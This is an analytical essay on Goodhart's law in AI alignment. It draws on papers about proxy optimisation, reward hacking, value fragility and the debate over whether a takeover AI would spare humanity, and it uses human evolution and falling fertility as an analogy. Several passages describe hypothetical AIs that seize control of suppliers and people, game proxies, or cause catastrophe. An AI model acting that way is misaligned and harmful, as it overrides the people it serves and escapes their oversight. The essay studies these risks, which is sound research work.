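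Real errors probably do depend on the target. Kwa and colleagues say the same of reward models, and suggest that this dependence explains why researchers have measured a fall in true performance under heavy optimisation even though rewards look light-tailed. The substitutes discussed earlier are another example, since they combine a high U with a low V.

The limit on the damage also depends on the outcome of a random choice. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare random behaviour with the skilled pursuit of a random goal. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues focus on settings where nearly all outcomes are worth very little compared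 with the current world, so the second robot does far worse than the first. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between those of the two robots' outcomes.

They then establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising almost any fixed proxy that scores outcomes. To avoid this, the proxy would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Under the same conditions, an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree produces valuable results, which completes the claimed pattern of good results at moderate power and terrible ones at high power. But the result depends on the proxy staying fixed and the agent fully maximising it, and the theorem doesn't establish how much an AI learns about human preferences from training on human text and feedback.

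Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that a strong Goodhart effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so a proxy leaves many things unconstrained, and the error could grow along any of them. Since nobody can write down the true target, nobody can measure the tails of the error or predict where further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise.

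Their case for caution is stronger than their case for the default. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover specific families of distributions, and not knowing which one applies gives no particular reason to expect the worst. Their argument is also mainly about training, where optimisation selects among possible models, whereas the claim about a growing gap concerns a trained AI choosing among its options. The same mathematics applies to both, but the distributions may differ. Training does provide a current example of extremal Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that strong optimisation pushes models towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

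### The angle between proxy and target

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the same rise and fall without random errors. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward for each action. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides and corners, and each reward function corresponds to a direction across it. Two reward functions are similar if the angle between their directions is small. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

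A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can turn down. Let each policy be a point (p, q), with

$$U = q, \qquad V = 0.8q + 0.6p$$

The angle between the two directions is about 37 degrees. The agent starts at (0, 0) and always moves in whichever direction raises U fastest. It first goes straight up, raising both U and V, until it reaches the edge of the region at (0, 5), where V is 4. This edge slopes upwards to the left, so the agent can still raise U by moving along it. By the time it reaches the corner at (−6, 8), U has risen to 8 and V has fallen to 2.8.

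The proxy U and the target V pointed in broadly the same direction throughout. V fell because the edge deflected the agent into a direction that was still slightly good for U but bad for V. Such a deflection is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, but the risk recurs at each new edge.

Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. As they optimised the proxy harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, fully maximising the proxy produced at least as much true reward as stopping at any earlier point they tested. The experiments show that true reward often doesn't decline, even in a fixed region with simple rewards. But the 19.3% isn't an estimate of the risk from real systems, because human preferences and an AI's drives aren't random pairs of rewards.

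The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose developers know that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ. A step is certain to help the target only if the angle between the step and the proxy is less than 90° − θ. In terms of the proxy alone, the agent should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in } U}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \lVert U \rVert$$

where ‖U‖ is the gain per unit of distance when moving directly along U. In the example ‖U‖ is 1 and sin θ is 0.6. Sliding along the edge gains only about 0.45 per unit of distance, so the agent stops at (0, 5), where V is at its highest along the path.

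Now suppose the edge slopes upwards to the right instead. The agent could slide along it to (6, 8), where V would be 10. The rule still stops it at the same place, with V at 4, because the proxy rises at the same rate in both cases. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Quantilizers, which choose at random among their better options, also trade some performance for safety. The rule's guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than developers thought.

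In this account the region stays the same and only the amount of optimisation increases. The effect of enlarging the region depends on its new shape. If the region in the first example doubles in every direction, the agent's final V doubles from 2.8 to 5.6. If only the left-hand boundary moves, from p = −6 to p = −30, the corner with the highest U moves to (−30, 20) and V falls to −2.

### Why expect the target to lose?

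The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objects, in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, that people often run two claims together. The first is that maximising U raises V less than maximising V would. This is true almost by definition, and it is why a shortfall can't be negative. The second is that V will eventually fall as U rises, and Armstrong points out that this depends on which target goes with which proxy. Given any U and V, define another target:

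$$V' = 2U - V$$

V′ equals U wherever V does, and exceeds U by the same amount wherever V is below it. So for every target that falls short when an agent maximises U, another gains more than anyone expected, and we can't tell the two apart from ordinary experience.

Something like V′ can be a natural thing to want, even though V′ looks contrived. In the earlier food example, V′ would be twice the sweetness minus the energy. Honey scores 7 and the sucralose drink scores 28, so the drink that ruined the agent's energy supply would suit someone with a sweet tooth who was trying to lose weight. Armstrong's example is a person who cares about everyone's average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy. If the worst-off become extremely well off, everyone else must be at least as well off.

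A commenter on the post replied that there must be a good reason for two quantities to stay correlated when an optimiser takes them far outside familiar conditions. Economic output and human flourishing have been correlated in the past, but that doesn't guarantee they would be in a world built to maximise output. By contrast, an object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons are correlated because of basic physics, and would stay correlated under almost any attempt to maximise one of them, short of making a black hole. V′ stays correlated with U only because its definition includes U.

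This is a good reply to the suggestion that rising and falling are equally likely, but it supports less than the full claim. If U stops being informative about V, V returns to its average level, as it did with independent heavy-tailed errors. V falls below average only if something makes a high U bad for V, such as competition for the same resources. Whether that happens depends on the particular drives and targets, and can't be derived from the mathematics alone. Arbital's smiles example suggests one such case, since making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but producing as many smiles as possible would leave no room for happy people.

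### New kinds of option

Most of these models represent a wider search as more draws from a fixed distribution, or as stricter selection from one. An AI that invents things also changes the distribution, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's change of process with the agent as the cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when deployed algorithms alter their surroundings, the resulting feedback could produce heavy-tailed errors, though they call this speculative. Maier and colleagues mention the same kind of feedback but leave it out of their argument because research on it is too preliminary.

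The difference can easily outweigh everything in the table above. With 100 options, a correlation of 0.8 gave a level of about 2.0 and a shortfall of about 0.5. Suppose the agent invents a new kind of option, with an average U of 3 instead of 0, the same spread, and a V of exactly 0. If it creates 100 of these, the highest U among them will be about 5.5. The agent will almost always choose that option, so the level will drop to about 0 and the shortfall will rise to about 2.5. Searching a million options of the old kind wouldn't usually help, because the highest U among those is only about 4.9.

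But suppose the new options also have an average V of 3, with the same spread and correlation as the old ones. The level then rises to about 5.0 and the shortfall stays at about 0.5. The old options are identical in the two cases, so we couldn't tell which kind of new options to expect by measuring the old ones, however precisely.

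## If an AI's drives are partly right, does more power bring more of the target or less?

Training might give an AI drives that only partly match what its trainers wanted. For example, a medical AI could care about patients' health but not their privacy, or care about both but far more about something of no use to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to end up doing much less good as it gains power. It might instead do more, since some of its new resources would go to things its trainers wanted. Simple models can produce either result, depending on their assumptions.

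### What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

Discussions of this question usually start with Stuart Russell's remark that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

The main reason to expect more power to bring less of the target is competition for resources. *Edge instantiation* uses Russell's remark to explain why an AI that maximises smiles would make them microscopic. Smaller smiles leave room for more of them, though the objective doesn't favour small size in itself.

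In a footnote to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the effect is certain in the simplest case. They cite the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which an agent with a linear objective can do as well at some corner of its options as anywhere else.

Suppose an agent has a fixed budget and can buy any of a thousand goods. The corners are the plans that spend the whole budget on a single good, plus the plan that buys nothing. A best plan is therefore to spend everything on the good that gives the most U per dollar and nothing on the others, even those the agent values almost as highly. With three scarce resources instead of one, there is still a best plan that produces at most three of the thousand goods.

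This shows how a small difference in weights can lead to an extreme choice, but it doesn't prove Russell's remark. Suppose an AI maximises x and ignores y, and the two vary independently between 0 and 1. Every point with x = 1 is equally good for the AI, including the one where y is 0.5. The theorem still holds, because two of those points are corners, but the AI has no reason to prefer them. An ignored variable goes to an extreme only if moving it helps with something the AI wants. The theorem also requires a linear objective, and an agent that wants each additional unit of something less than the last will often choose a mixture.

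An AI with a modest goal might seem to have no use for extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* tests this idea on an AI that makes widgets. It can make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI that wants as many as possible has an obvious reason to take over. Now suppose it wants exactly 15, with U = −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Because production is uncertain, the AI expects

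$$\mathbb{E}[U] = -\text{Var}(w) - (\mathbb{E}[w] - 15)^2$$

Good management can bring the second term to zero. To bring the variance to zero as well, the AI would have to control everything that might disrupt production, including its suppliers and any people who could get in its way. So even an ordinary target can reward extreme control, though the reward is limited. If output already averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, perfect control can add at most 4 to the expected U. A fairly weak drive against interfering with people could outweigh that, but if the AI has no such drive, even a small gain is enough to favor extreme control.

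### When ignoring something does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out the effect of competition more generally. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world. More of any attribute increases V, but they all count toward a shared limit. The AI's U depends on only some of these attributes, and no attribute can fall below its minimum value.

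Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores will be at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could reduce an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one it cares about. This argument doesn't need a linear objective. They note, however, that the final state may not be bad, since an attribute's minimum can be tolerable.

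Their example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in U, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below 0. V starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, V rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are 5. But shifting more resources still raises U, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are 0. V is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

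Raising the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 10,000 gives the system more resources. Its final V rises from 14.1 to 141, and the best possible V rises from 20 to 200. More power brings more of the target even though the system ignores half of what people care about, but the shortfall also grows, from about 6 to 59.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions for the harm to be unlimited. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the attributes' benefits add up, the resources they require also add up, each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resources as it grows, and the resources required per unit of the attribute never become negligible. The second is that some ignored attribute has a low enough floor. Then V will end up below any given level, whichever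 incomplete set of attributes the designers choose.

The model keeps the limit and the floors fixed while the AI optimises for longer, so it doesn't directly describe an AI that gains new options. But it suggests that two kinds of power have different effects. More resources raise the limit, which can increase V even when U is badly incomplete. New technology may also lower a floor. A recommendation system can make a community less friendly, but it can't take away the community's food or air. An AI that could do that could remove far more of what it ignores.

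Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the AI leaves the ignored attributes exactly as they were, so a suitable U rises only when V does. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of those attributes. In the second, people keep revising U to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees some improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the AI might waste resources, the only guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible state if the AI never hinders the revisions.

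### Dividing a growing budget

An AI might care about the target but give it very little weight. Suppose the AI divides a budget B between v, the amount of the training target, and w, the amount of something only the AI wants. Each costs 1 per unit. The trainers want it to spend everything on v, so the shortfall is B − v.

Suppose first that both drives have diminishing returns:

$$U = a \log v + (1-a)\log w$$

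An extra unit of v adds a/v to U, and an extra unit of w adds (1 − a)/w. The agent maximizes U when these are equal, which gives v = aB. If a is 0.01, raising the budget B from 100 to 1,000,000 raises v from 1 to 10,000, but it also raises the shortfall, B − v, from 99 to 990,000. People get much more than before, but still only a hundredth of what they could have had.

If the drives are instead linear, so that U = av + (1 − a)w, the same weight makes each unit of w worth 0.99 to the agent and each unit of v only 0.01. The agent therefore chooses no v at any budget. This result, called a corner solution in linear programming, holds for any a below one half.

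A drive with diminishing returns can also compete with a linear one:

| Value placed on v | Value placed on w | v bought when B = 100 | v bought when B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 log v | 0.99 log w | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 v | 0.99 w | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 v | 0.99 log w | 1 | 999,901 |
| 0.01 log v | 0.99 w | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weight on the target is 0.01 in every row, yet at the larger budget, spending on v ranges from nothing to almost the whole budget. The difference comes from how quickly the agent's interest in each good fades as it gets more. The agent in the third row stops at 99 units of w and spends all its remaining money on the target. The agent in the fourth row soon has all the v it wants and spends everything else on w. At a budget of 100, the agents in the first and third rows make the same purchases, so you couldn't tell from watching them which would later give people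 a hundredth of its wealth and which nearly all of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one it can never fully satisfy. An AI with such a preference can still spend resources on its others. The agent in the first row always wants more w, but it still spends 1% of its budget on the target. A rival drive can cut the target's share to almost nothing only if it also weakens more slowly than the drive for the target.

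An AI could value everything people value and still trade those things off badly. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a paper from Dovetail Research, proves how bad this can get. Call a state efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If training guarantees only that the AI wants more of every attribute, the worst it can do is settle on the efficient state that people like least. In the paper's example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. But if people would find every efficient state acceptable, no mistake of this kind could lead to disaster. The theorem covers what training could produce and doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

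### Adding a substitute

In the logarithmic case, the target got a fixed share of a growing budget. Now suppose that the agent learns to make a substitute, s, which also costs 1 per unit and satisfies the same drive k times as well as the real thing:

$$U = a\log(v + ks) + (1-a)\log w$$

The agent still spends aB on this drive. If k is even slightly greater than 1, all of that money goes to the substitute and v falls to 0. With a budget of 1,000,000, inventing a substitute that is 1% better reduces v from 10,000 to 0. Diminishing returns don't protect the target here, because they apply to the total, v + ks, and the agent doesn't care whether that total comes from v or s.

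The target would keep a share if some part of the drive could be satisfied only by the real thing. Let k be 2, and suppose a tenth of the drive's weight goes to v alone:

$$U = 0.001\log v + 0.009\log(v+2s) + 0.99\log w$$

The agent now buys 2,000 units of v with a budget of 1,000,000, and v again grows in proportion to the budget. Even if the agent only weakly prefers v itself, it can still spend a share of its budget on v, as long as that preference has diminishing returns and nobody invents a substitute that satisfies it too.

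### Would it be enough for an AI to care a little?

These cases help explain a long-running disagreement about whether a superintelligence would leave people anything. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that partly instilling human values in an AI doesn't ensure that part of the future will reflect those values. Once an AI can reshape the world, they write, people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of its "most preferred reachable outcome". They distinguish partly instilled values from the right values held at a low weight (the third row of the table), which would guide the AI's actions once its other desires were satisfied. They expect something closer to the substitute case, in which an AI has drives that resemble concern for people but prefers to satisfy them in some other way.

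Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks it quite plausible that an AI would care slightly about what people want. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. These amounts are so small that even a very weak preference for or against people's survival would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on many causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters.

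Christiano was arguing against near certainty of a bad outcome, not predicting a safe one. In the same comment, he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, partly because AIs at war with each other might urgently need people's resources.

Much of this dispute is about how much people would get, not how far that would fall short of what was possible. In the logarithmic case, an AI that gave people a weight of one billionth would spend a billionth of its resources on them. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so people could be better off than they are today while missing out on nearly everything the AI could have given them. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and they doubt that people would get even this much.

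Sparing humanity would take few resources, which helps Christiano's case even if the AI's drives are linear. Such an AI wouldn't pursue the target in small amounts, but sparing humanity is a single choice, and the AI would make it if it valued people's survival more than whatever else it could do with those resources. If it cared less about people, sparing them would have to take fewer resources for it to make that choice.

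However, an AI that prefers a substitute may not preserve the original, even if doing so would take few resources. Soares replied that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but he didn't count it as survival if the AI replaced them with an optimised copy. He compared this to people who want to preserve nature but would also like to end the suffering of wild animals. With enough power, they might change nature so much that little of the original remained.

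Christiano answers that people care a little about what actual cows want, as well as liking to have cows around. Some better cow-shaped object might satisfy the liking alone. A drive directed at the wishes of existing people would be harder to satisfy with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

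They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and a long list of bad interpretations is weak evidence that an AI would adopt one, because training doesn't pick interpretations at random. Christiano notes that people evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone intending it, whereas developers deliberately reward AIs for treating people well and train them to imitate people who do. Soares doubts that human kindness is a good precedent, because people would usually rather improve a weaker creature by their own standards than give it what it wants.

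Christiano's point about how little an AI would give up by keeping humans alive is a strong reason not to treat extinction as the near-certain result of an imperfect AI. But it doesn't show that an AI would care about the right thing, which would require a drive that no invention could satisfy better than living people can. Neither side has shown how likely training is to produce such a drive.

### How fragile is human value?

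The broader idea behind this disagreement is the fragility of value, which Carlsmith (2024) defines in *Value fragility and AI takeover* as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, from a 2009 essay, an AI shares every human value except the desire for novelty, so it works out the best possible day and repeats it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could get an AI that close to human values could probably also stop it before it acted on the mistake. But they think the example shows that getting most values right may not be enough.

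How much is lost depends on how the parts of human value combine. Suppose people care about ten attributes equally, V is the sum of their square roots, and an AI that ignores one of them divides its budget evenly among the other nine. V will be only about 5% below its maximum. If V is instead the product of the ten attributes, it will be zero however large the budget. The endlessly repeated day seems horrifying because novelty seems to multiply the value of other things, so without it people may get little from another million years of friendship or music. Other values may be less essential to the rest.

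Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's more recent comment that the book doesn't rely heavily on this older argument, because current methods are unlikely to come that close. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be substitutes more than missing values.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could create a nearly worthless world by pursuing them hard enough. But he also complains that nobody has worked out the theory rigorously, and calls both Russell's remark and the appeal to linear programming "notably insufficient". There are also some clear exceptions. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may be content with many different futures, and an AI that cares how things go by other people's standards has a reason to leave room for values it doesn't share.

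The theorem by Marklund and colleagues is more rigorous, but it relies on a strong assumption about how values generalise. They give a lower limit on the amount of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{information needed} \ge \frac{D}{p}$$

D measures roughly how much information it takes to identify one safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. If p is one in a million, designers need about a million times as much information, because most of the safe outcomes they specify will be unattainable.

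In the basic version of the theorem, knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Partly right drives are then of little use, since an AI could be right about a million outcomes and have no idea about the next. Human values are more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that a designer could still have to cover millions or billions of groups. But this version assumes that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of another, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. If an AI can learn general principles from examples, as people do, it may need much less information than the theorem suggests.

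Carlsmith also objects that the usual arguments for fragility would apply to people. Humans differ from one another, and each person changes over time, so by the same reasoning, extreme optimisation of one person's values should produce a world that others find nearly worthless. One reply is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other. Carlsmith grants this, but adds that if the argument also gives worrying results for humans, we should worry about powerful humans too.

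However, two people can pursue different goals without either losing much. Suppose one gives music a weight of 0.51 and gardens a weight of 0.49, the other does the reverse, and both have linear preferences. With unlimited power, one would fill the world with music and the other would fill it with gardens. They would disagree about everything they built, yet each would lose only about 4% by living in the other's world. The loss is nearly total only if what one likes best is almost worthless to the other. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether the characters that today's AIs display are that far from the human range.

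## What happened to human preferences when technology widened human options?

The mathematics doesn't determine which kinds of new options an agent will invent, so Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the example of humans, the one species that has invented a great many. In their comparison, natural selection is the trainer and inclusive genetic fitness is the training target. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how many copies of its genes an individual passes on, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share those genes.

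### Natural selection as the trainer

The comparison works because natural selection, like training, acts on results. A gene variant that led to more surviving descendants became common regardless of the motives it gave its carriers.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why those motives didn't include fitness itself. In principle, an animal could care only about passing on its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would have no reason to use contraception. But it would need the concept of fitness and a detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success, which biologists have only worked out recently. An early animal could enjoy fat without knowing any of this, just as the squirrel can have an urge to hide nuts without knowing why.

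Selection therefore gave our ancestors brains that found food, sex, status and the company of their children rewarding. In the essay's phrase, a single goal had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors later became able to plan, selection didn't rebuild their motives around fitness, so they used the ability to get more of what they already enjoyed.

In the notation used so far, V is reproductive success, U is the whole mixture of human drives, and S has grown from what a band of foragers could reach to what modern technology offers. Human drives have probably changed little in that time, so human history is close to a test of what happens when S expands while U stays fixed.

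### Sugar and sweeteners

Americans ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year on average in the 1800s and now eat more than 100, according to *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020). A hundred pounds a year is nearly 500 calories a day. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, so less than three ounces would be as sweet as those hundred pounds. But Tan and colleagues judge that artificial sweeteners have had a negligible effect on how much sugar people eat or crave, after more than four decades in consumer products. If people wanted only sweetness, you might expect these sweeteners to have replaced much of the sugar.

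Their experiments suggest a reason. The researchers gave mice a choice between a glucose solution and one of the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that were equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost nothing but glucose. Mice that lacked the receptors for sweet taste made the same switch, so something other than taste was guiding them.

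Tan and colleagues traced the preference to the gut. Glucose in the intestine triggers a signal along the vagus nerve to a group of brainstem neurons that barely respond to sweetener. After the researchers silenced those neurons, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water but never learned to prefer sugar to sweetener.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) identified cells in the gut lining that distinguish sugar from sucralose (*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*). When they used light to switch these cells off in mice that had already learned to prefer sugar, the preference for sugar was 58.9%, close to the 50% that indicates indifference, compared with 90.8% in control mice under the same light. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a similar signal for fat.

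So sucralose satisfies only part of the drive that leads animals to sweet food. The gut signal responds to sugar but not to sucralose, and in an earlier model, a substitute can't completely replace the original if part of the drive responds only to the original.

But the gut signal is also a proxy for energy. Tan and colleagues tested MDG, a molecule that resembles glucose but that the body can't use for energy. Mice came to prefer it to sweetener, just as they preferred glucose. Fructose, which does supply energy, didn't activate the circuit. The researchers suggest that chemists might develop a sweetener that works on both the tongue and the gut, which they hope would help people eat less sugar. Such a sweetener would also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's pattern, because people would be using a better understanding of their own drive to invent a better substitute.

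Even that substitute might not be perfect. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* found that mice much preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to flavours paired with infusions of MDG. Infusing glucose into the vein that leads from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, while infusing MDG did not. The body apparently detects usable energy at a later stage as well.

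Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice, though Buchanan and colleagues also tested gut tissue from one human donor and found that sugar triggered the relevant chemical signal and sucralose didn't. Charles Zuker, the senior scientist on the Tan study, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, a medical research institute. But *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal experiments don't establish what determines children's choices. It's also uncertain how the signal travels from gut to brain. *Learning of food preferences* cites several experiments in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut branches of the vagus nerve. The evidence that animals distinguish sugar from sweetener is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they do it.

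The sucralose example is also weak because selection never favoured energy for its own sake. Energy helped our ancestors survive and have children because they were often short of it. For someone who already eats too much, a diet drink may do more for health and fertility than a sugary one. The hundred pounds of real sugar probably depart further from the target than any amount of sucralose, so the candy bar in Yudkowsky's earlier essay is the better example. It shows that an agent can also miss its training target by getting far too much of something that used to be good for it.

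### Births and contraception

Reproduction is a more direct test, because having descendants is nearly the target. The world's fertility rate, the number of births a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates, was 5.0 in 1960, according to *How declines in fertility rates are informing responses within health systems*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run without migration, and more than two-thirds of people now live in countries below that level, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. Chamie (2026), in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, puts the American rate at 1.6. Singapore's rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement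 rate for the first time*, and Singapore's government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement, which they say has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. Their paper is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

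Contraception looks like the sucralose of reproduction, since it lets people satisfy a drive for sex without having children. It is certainly common. Nearly 78% of women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method in 2024, according to United Nations figures in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*

The timing doesn't fit the idea that new contraceptives caused the decline, though. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* points out that Japan legalised the contraceptive pill only in 1999, decades after its fertility began to fall. Albania's fertility dropped dramatically between 1960 and 1990, although contraception wasn't legal there until 1992. Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines saw steep declines in the 1960s and 1970s without official support for modern family planning. People in these countries must have been preventing births somehow, but the paper treats contraception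 as a way to have fewer children, not as the reason people want fewer.

Demographers disagree about those reasons. *How declines in fertility rates are informing responses within health systems* names women's education and contraceptive use as the main drivers, with contributions from city life, paid work and a growing preference for small families. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* stresses that births fall only after death rates do, when parents no longer need many births to end up with a family. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that any of the usual explanations is enough. They find that most of the recent drop has occurred outside rich countries and among women with less money and schooling, which education alone can't easily explain. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

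On most of these accounts, people have fewer children mainly because other things they want have become easier to get, or because children have become more expensive by comparison. The decline still supports a growing gap, since new options are drawing people away from the target. But it looks more like an agent dividing its budget between rival drives, so it gives less support to the more specific idea that people have found a substitute that satisfies their wish for children better than children do.

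### More people, fewer children each

The human population reached 8.2 billion even as fertility fell. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, and gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century. Most of the growth until 2054 will come from the large number of young people already alive. Measured by population, humans have been very successful at reproducing, and technology is the reason.

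However, total population is a generous measure, because selection doesn't favour large species as such. A gene variant can spread even while the population shrinks, as long as it leaves more copies than other variants. The number of surviving children per person is closer to what selection acts on, and it has changed quite differently from total population over time.

For most of history, the number of surviving children must have been barely above two per woman. If about five million people were alive when farming began some 10,000 years ago, a common rough estimate, the population has grown to 8.2 billion at an average rate of less than 2% per generation. Women gave birth to far more than two children, but many of the children died. When death rates fell before birth rates did, the number of survivors rose sharply, and it has since come down again.

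The table below shows the pattern. The figure of 2.25 children per woman is the United Nations estimate for 2024. The other inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that women could bear seven children on average if they tried to have as many as possible.

| Period | Births per woman | Share who survive | Level: surviving children | Most possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before modern medicine | 6 | 1/3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
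| After death rates fall | 6 | 2/3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Today | 2.25 | 95% | 2.1 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The number of children people raise doubled and then returned to about where it started, but the gap between that number and the most they could raise has grown enormously. Nearly all of that growth comes from the rise in the maximum. Medicine and plentiful food would now let parents raise almost every child they had, but most people have used those advantages for something else.

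Individuals can fall even further short of their potential fitness than the species does. A man who donated to enough sperm banks could have hundreds of children with almost no effort or expense, and a few men do, but hardly anyone else is interested. This is probably the most striking evidence that people don't pursue fitness. But it exaggerates how far the species falls short, because every child has one mother and one father, so men can't all have hundreds of children.

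The human record therefore supports the claim much better in one sense than in another. The shortfall in reproduction grew with human power, but reproduction per person hasn't fallen below its long-run average worldwide. It has in countries such as Singapore, and it will worldwide if fertility elsewhere falls in the same way.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala objects that this comparison uses the wrong V, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself the thing selected.

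Suppose, as in Sotala's example, that you have 100 moths and want to breed them for light colouring. You let all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of its genes, every copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and every copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. You wanted light moths, and these fitness figures measure how strongly you favoured them. It would be odd to say that you were trying to produce fit moths, even though the light variant is fitter.

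The same equations apply when birds select which moths survive. In England, peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the trees and lighter again when the air cleared. Selection can also reduce a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and take over, but once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

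On this view, selection gave humans many separate drives, including drives to have sex, have children, look after them and do quite different things, and people still have all of these drives. People have also long limited their families. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia. Foragers have generally wanted fewer children than farmers, because young children are a burden to foragers but useful workers on farms. Sotala suggests that people in rich countries are weighing the same considerations as their ancestors, in conditions that favour small families. If so, an AI trained for a single purpose might keep it even more reliably than people have kept their drives.

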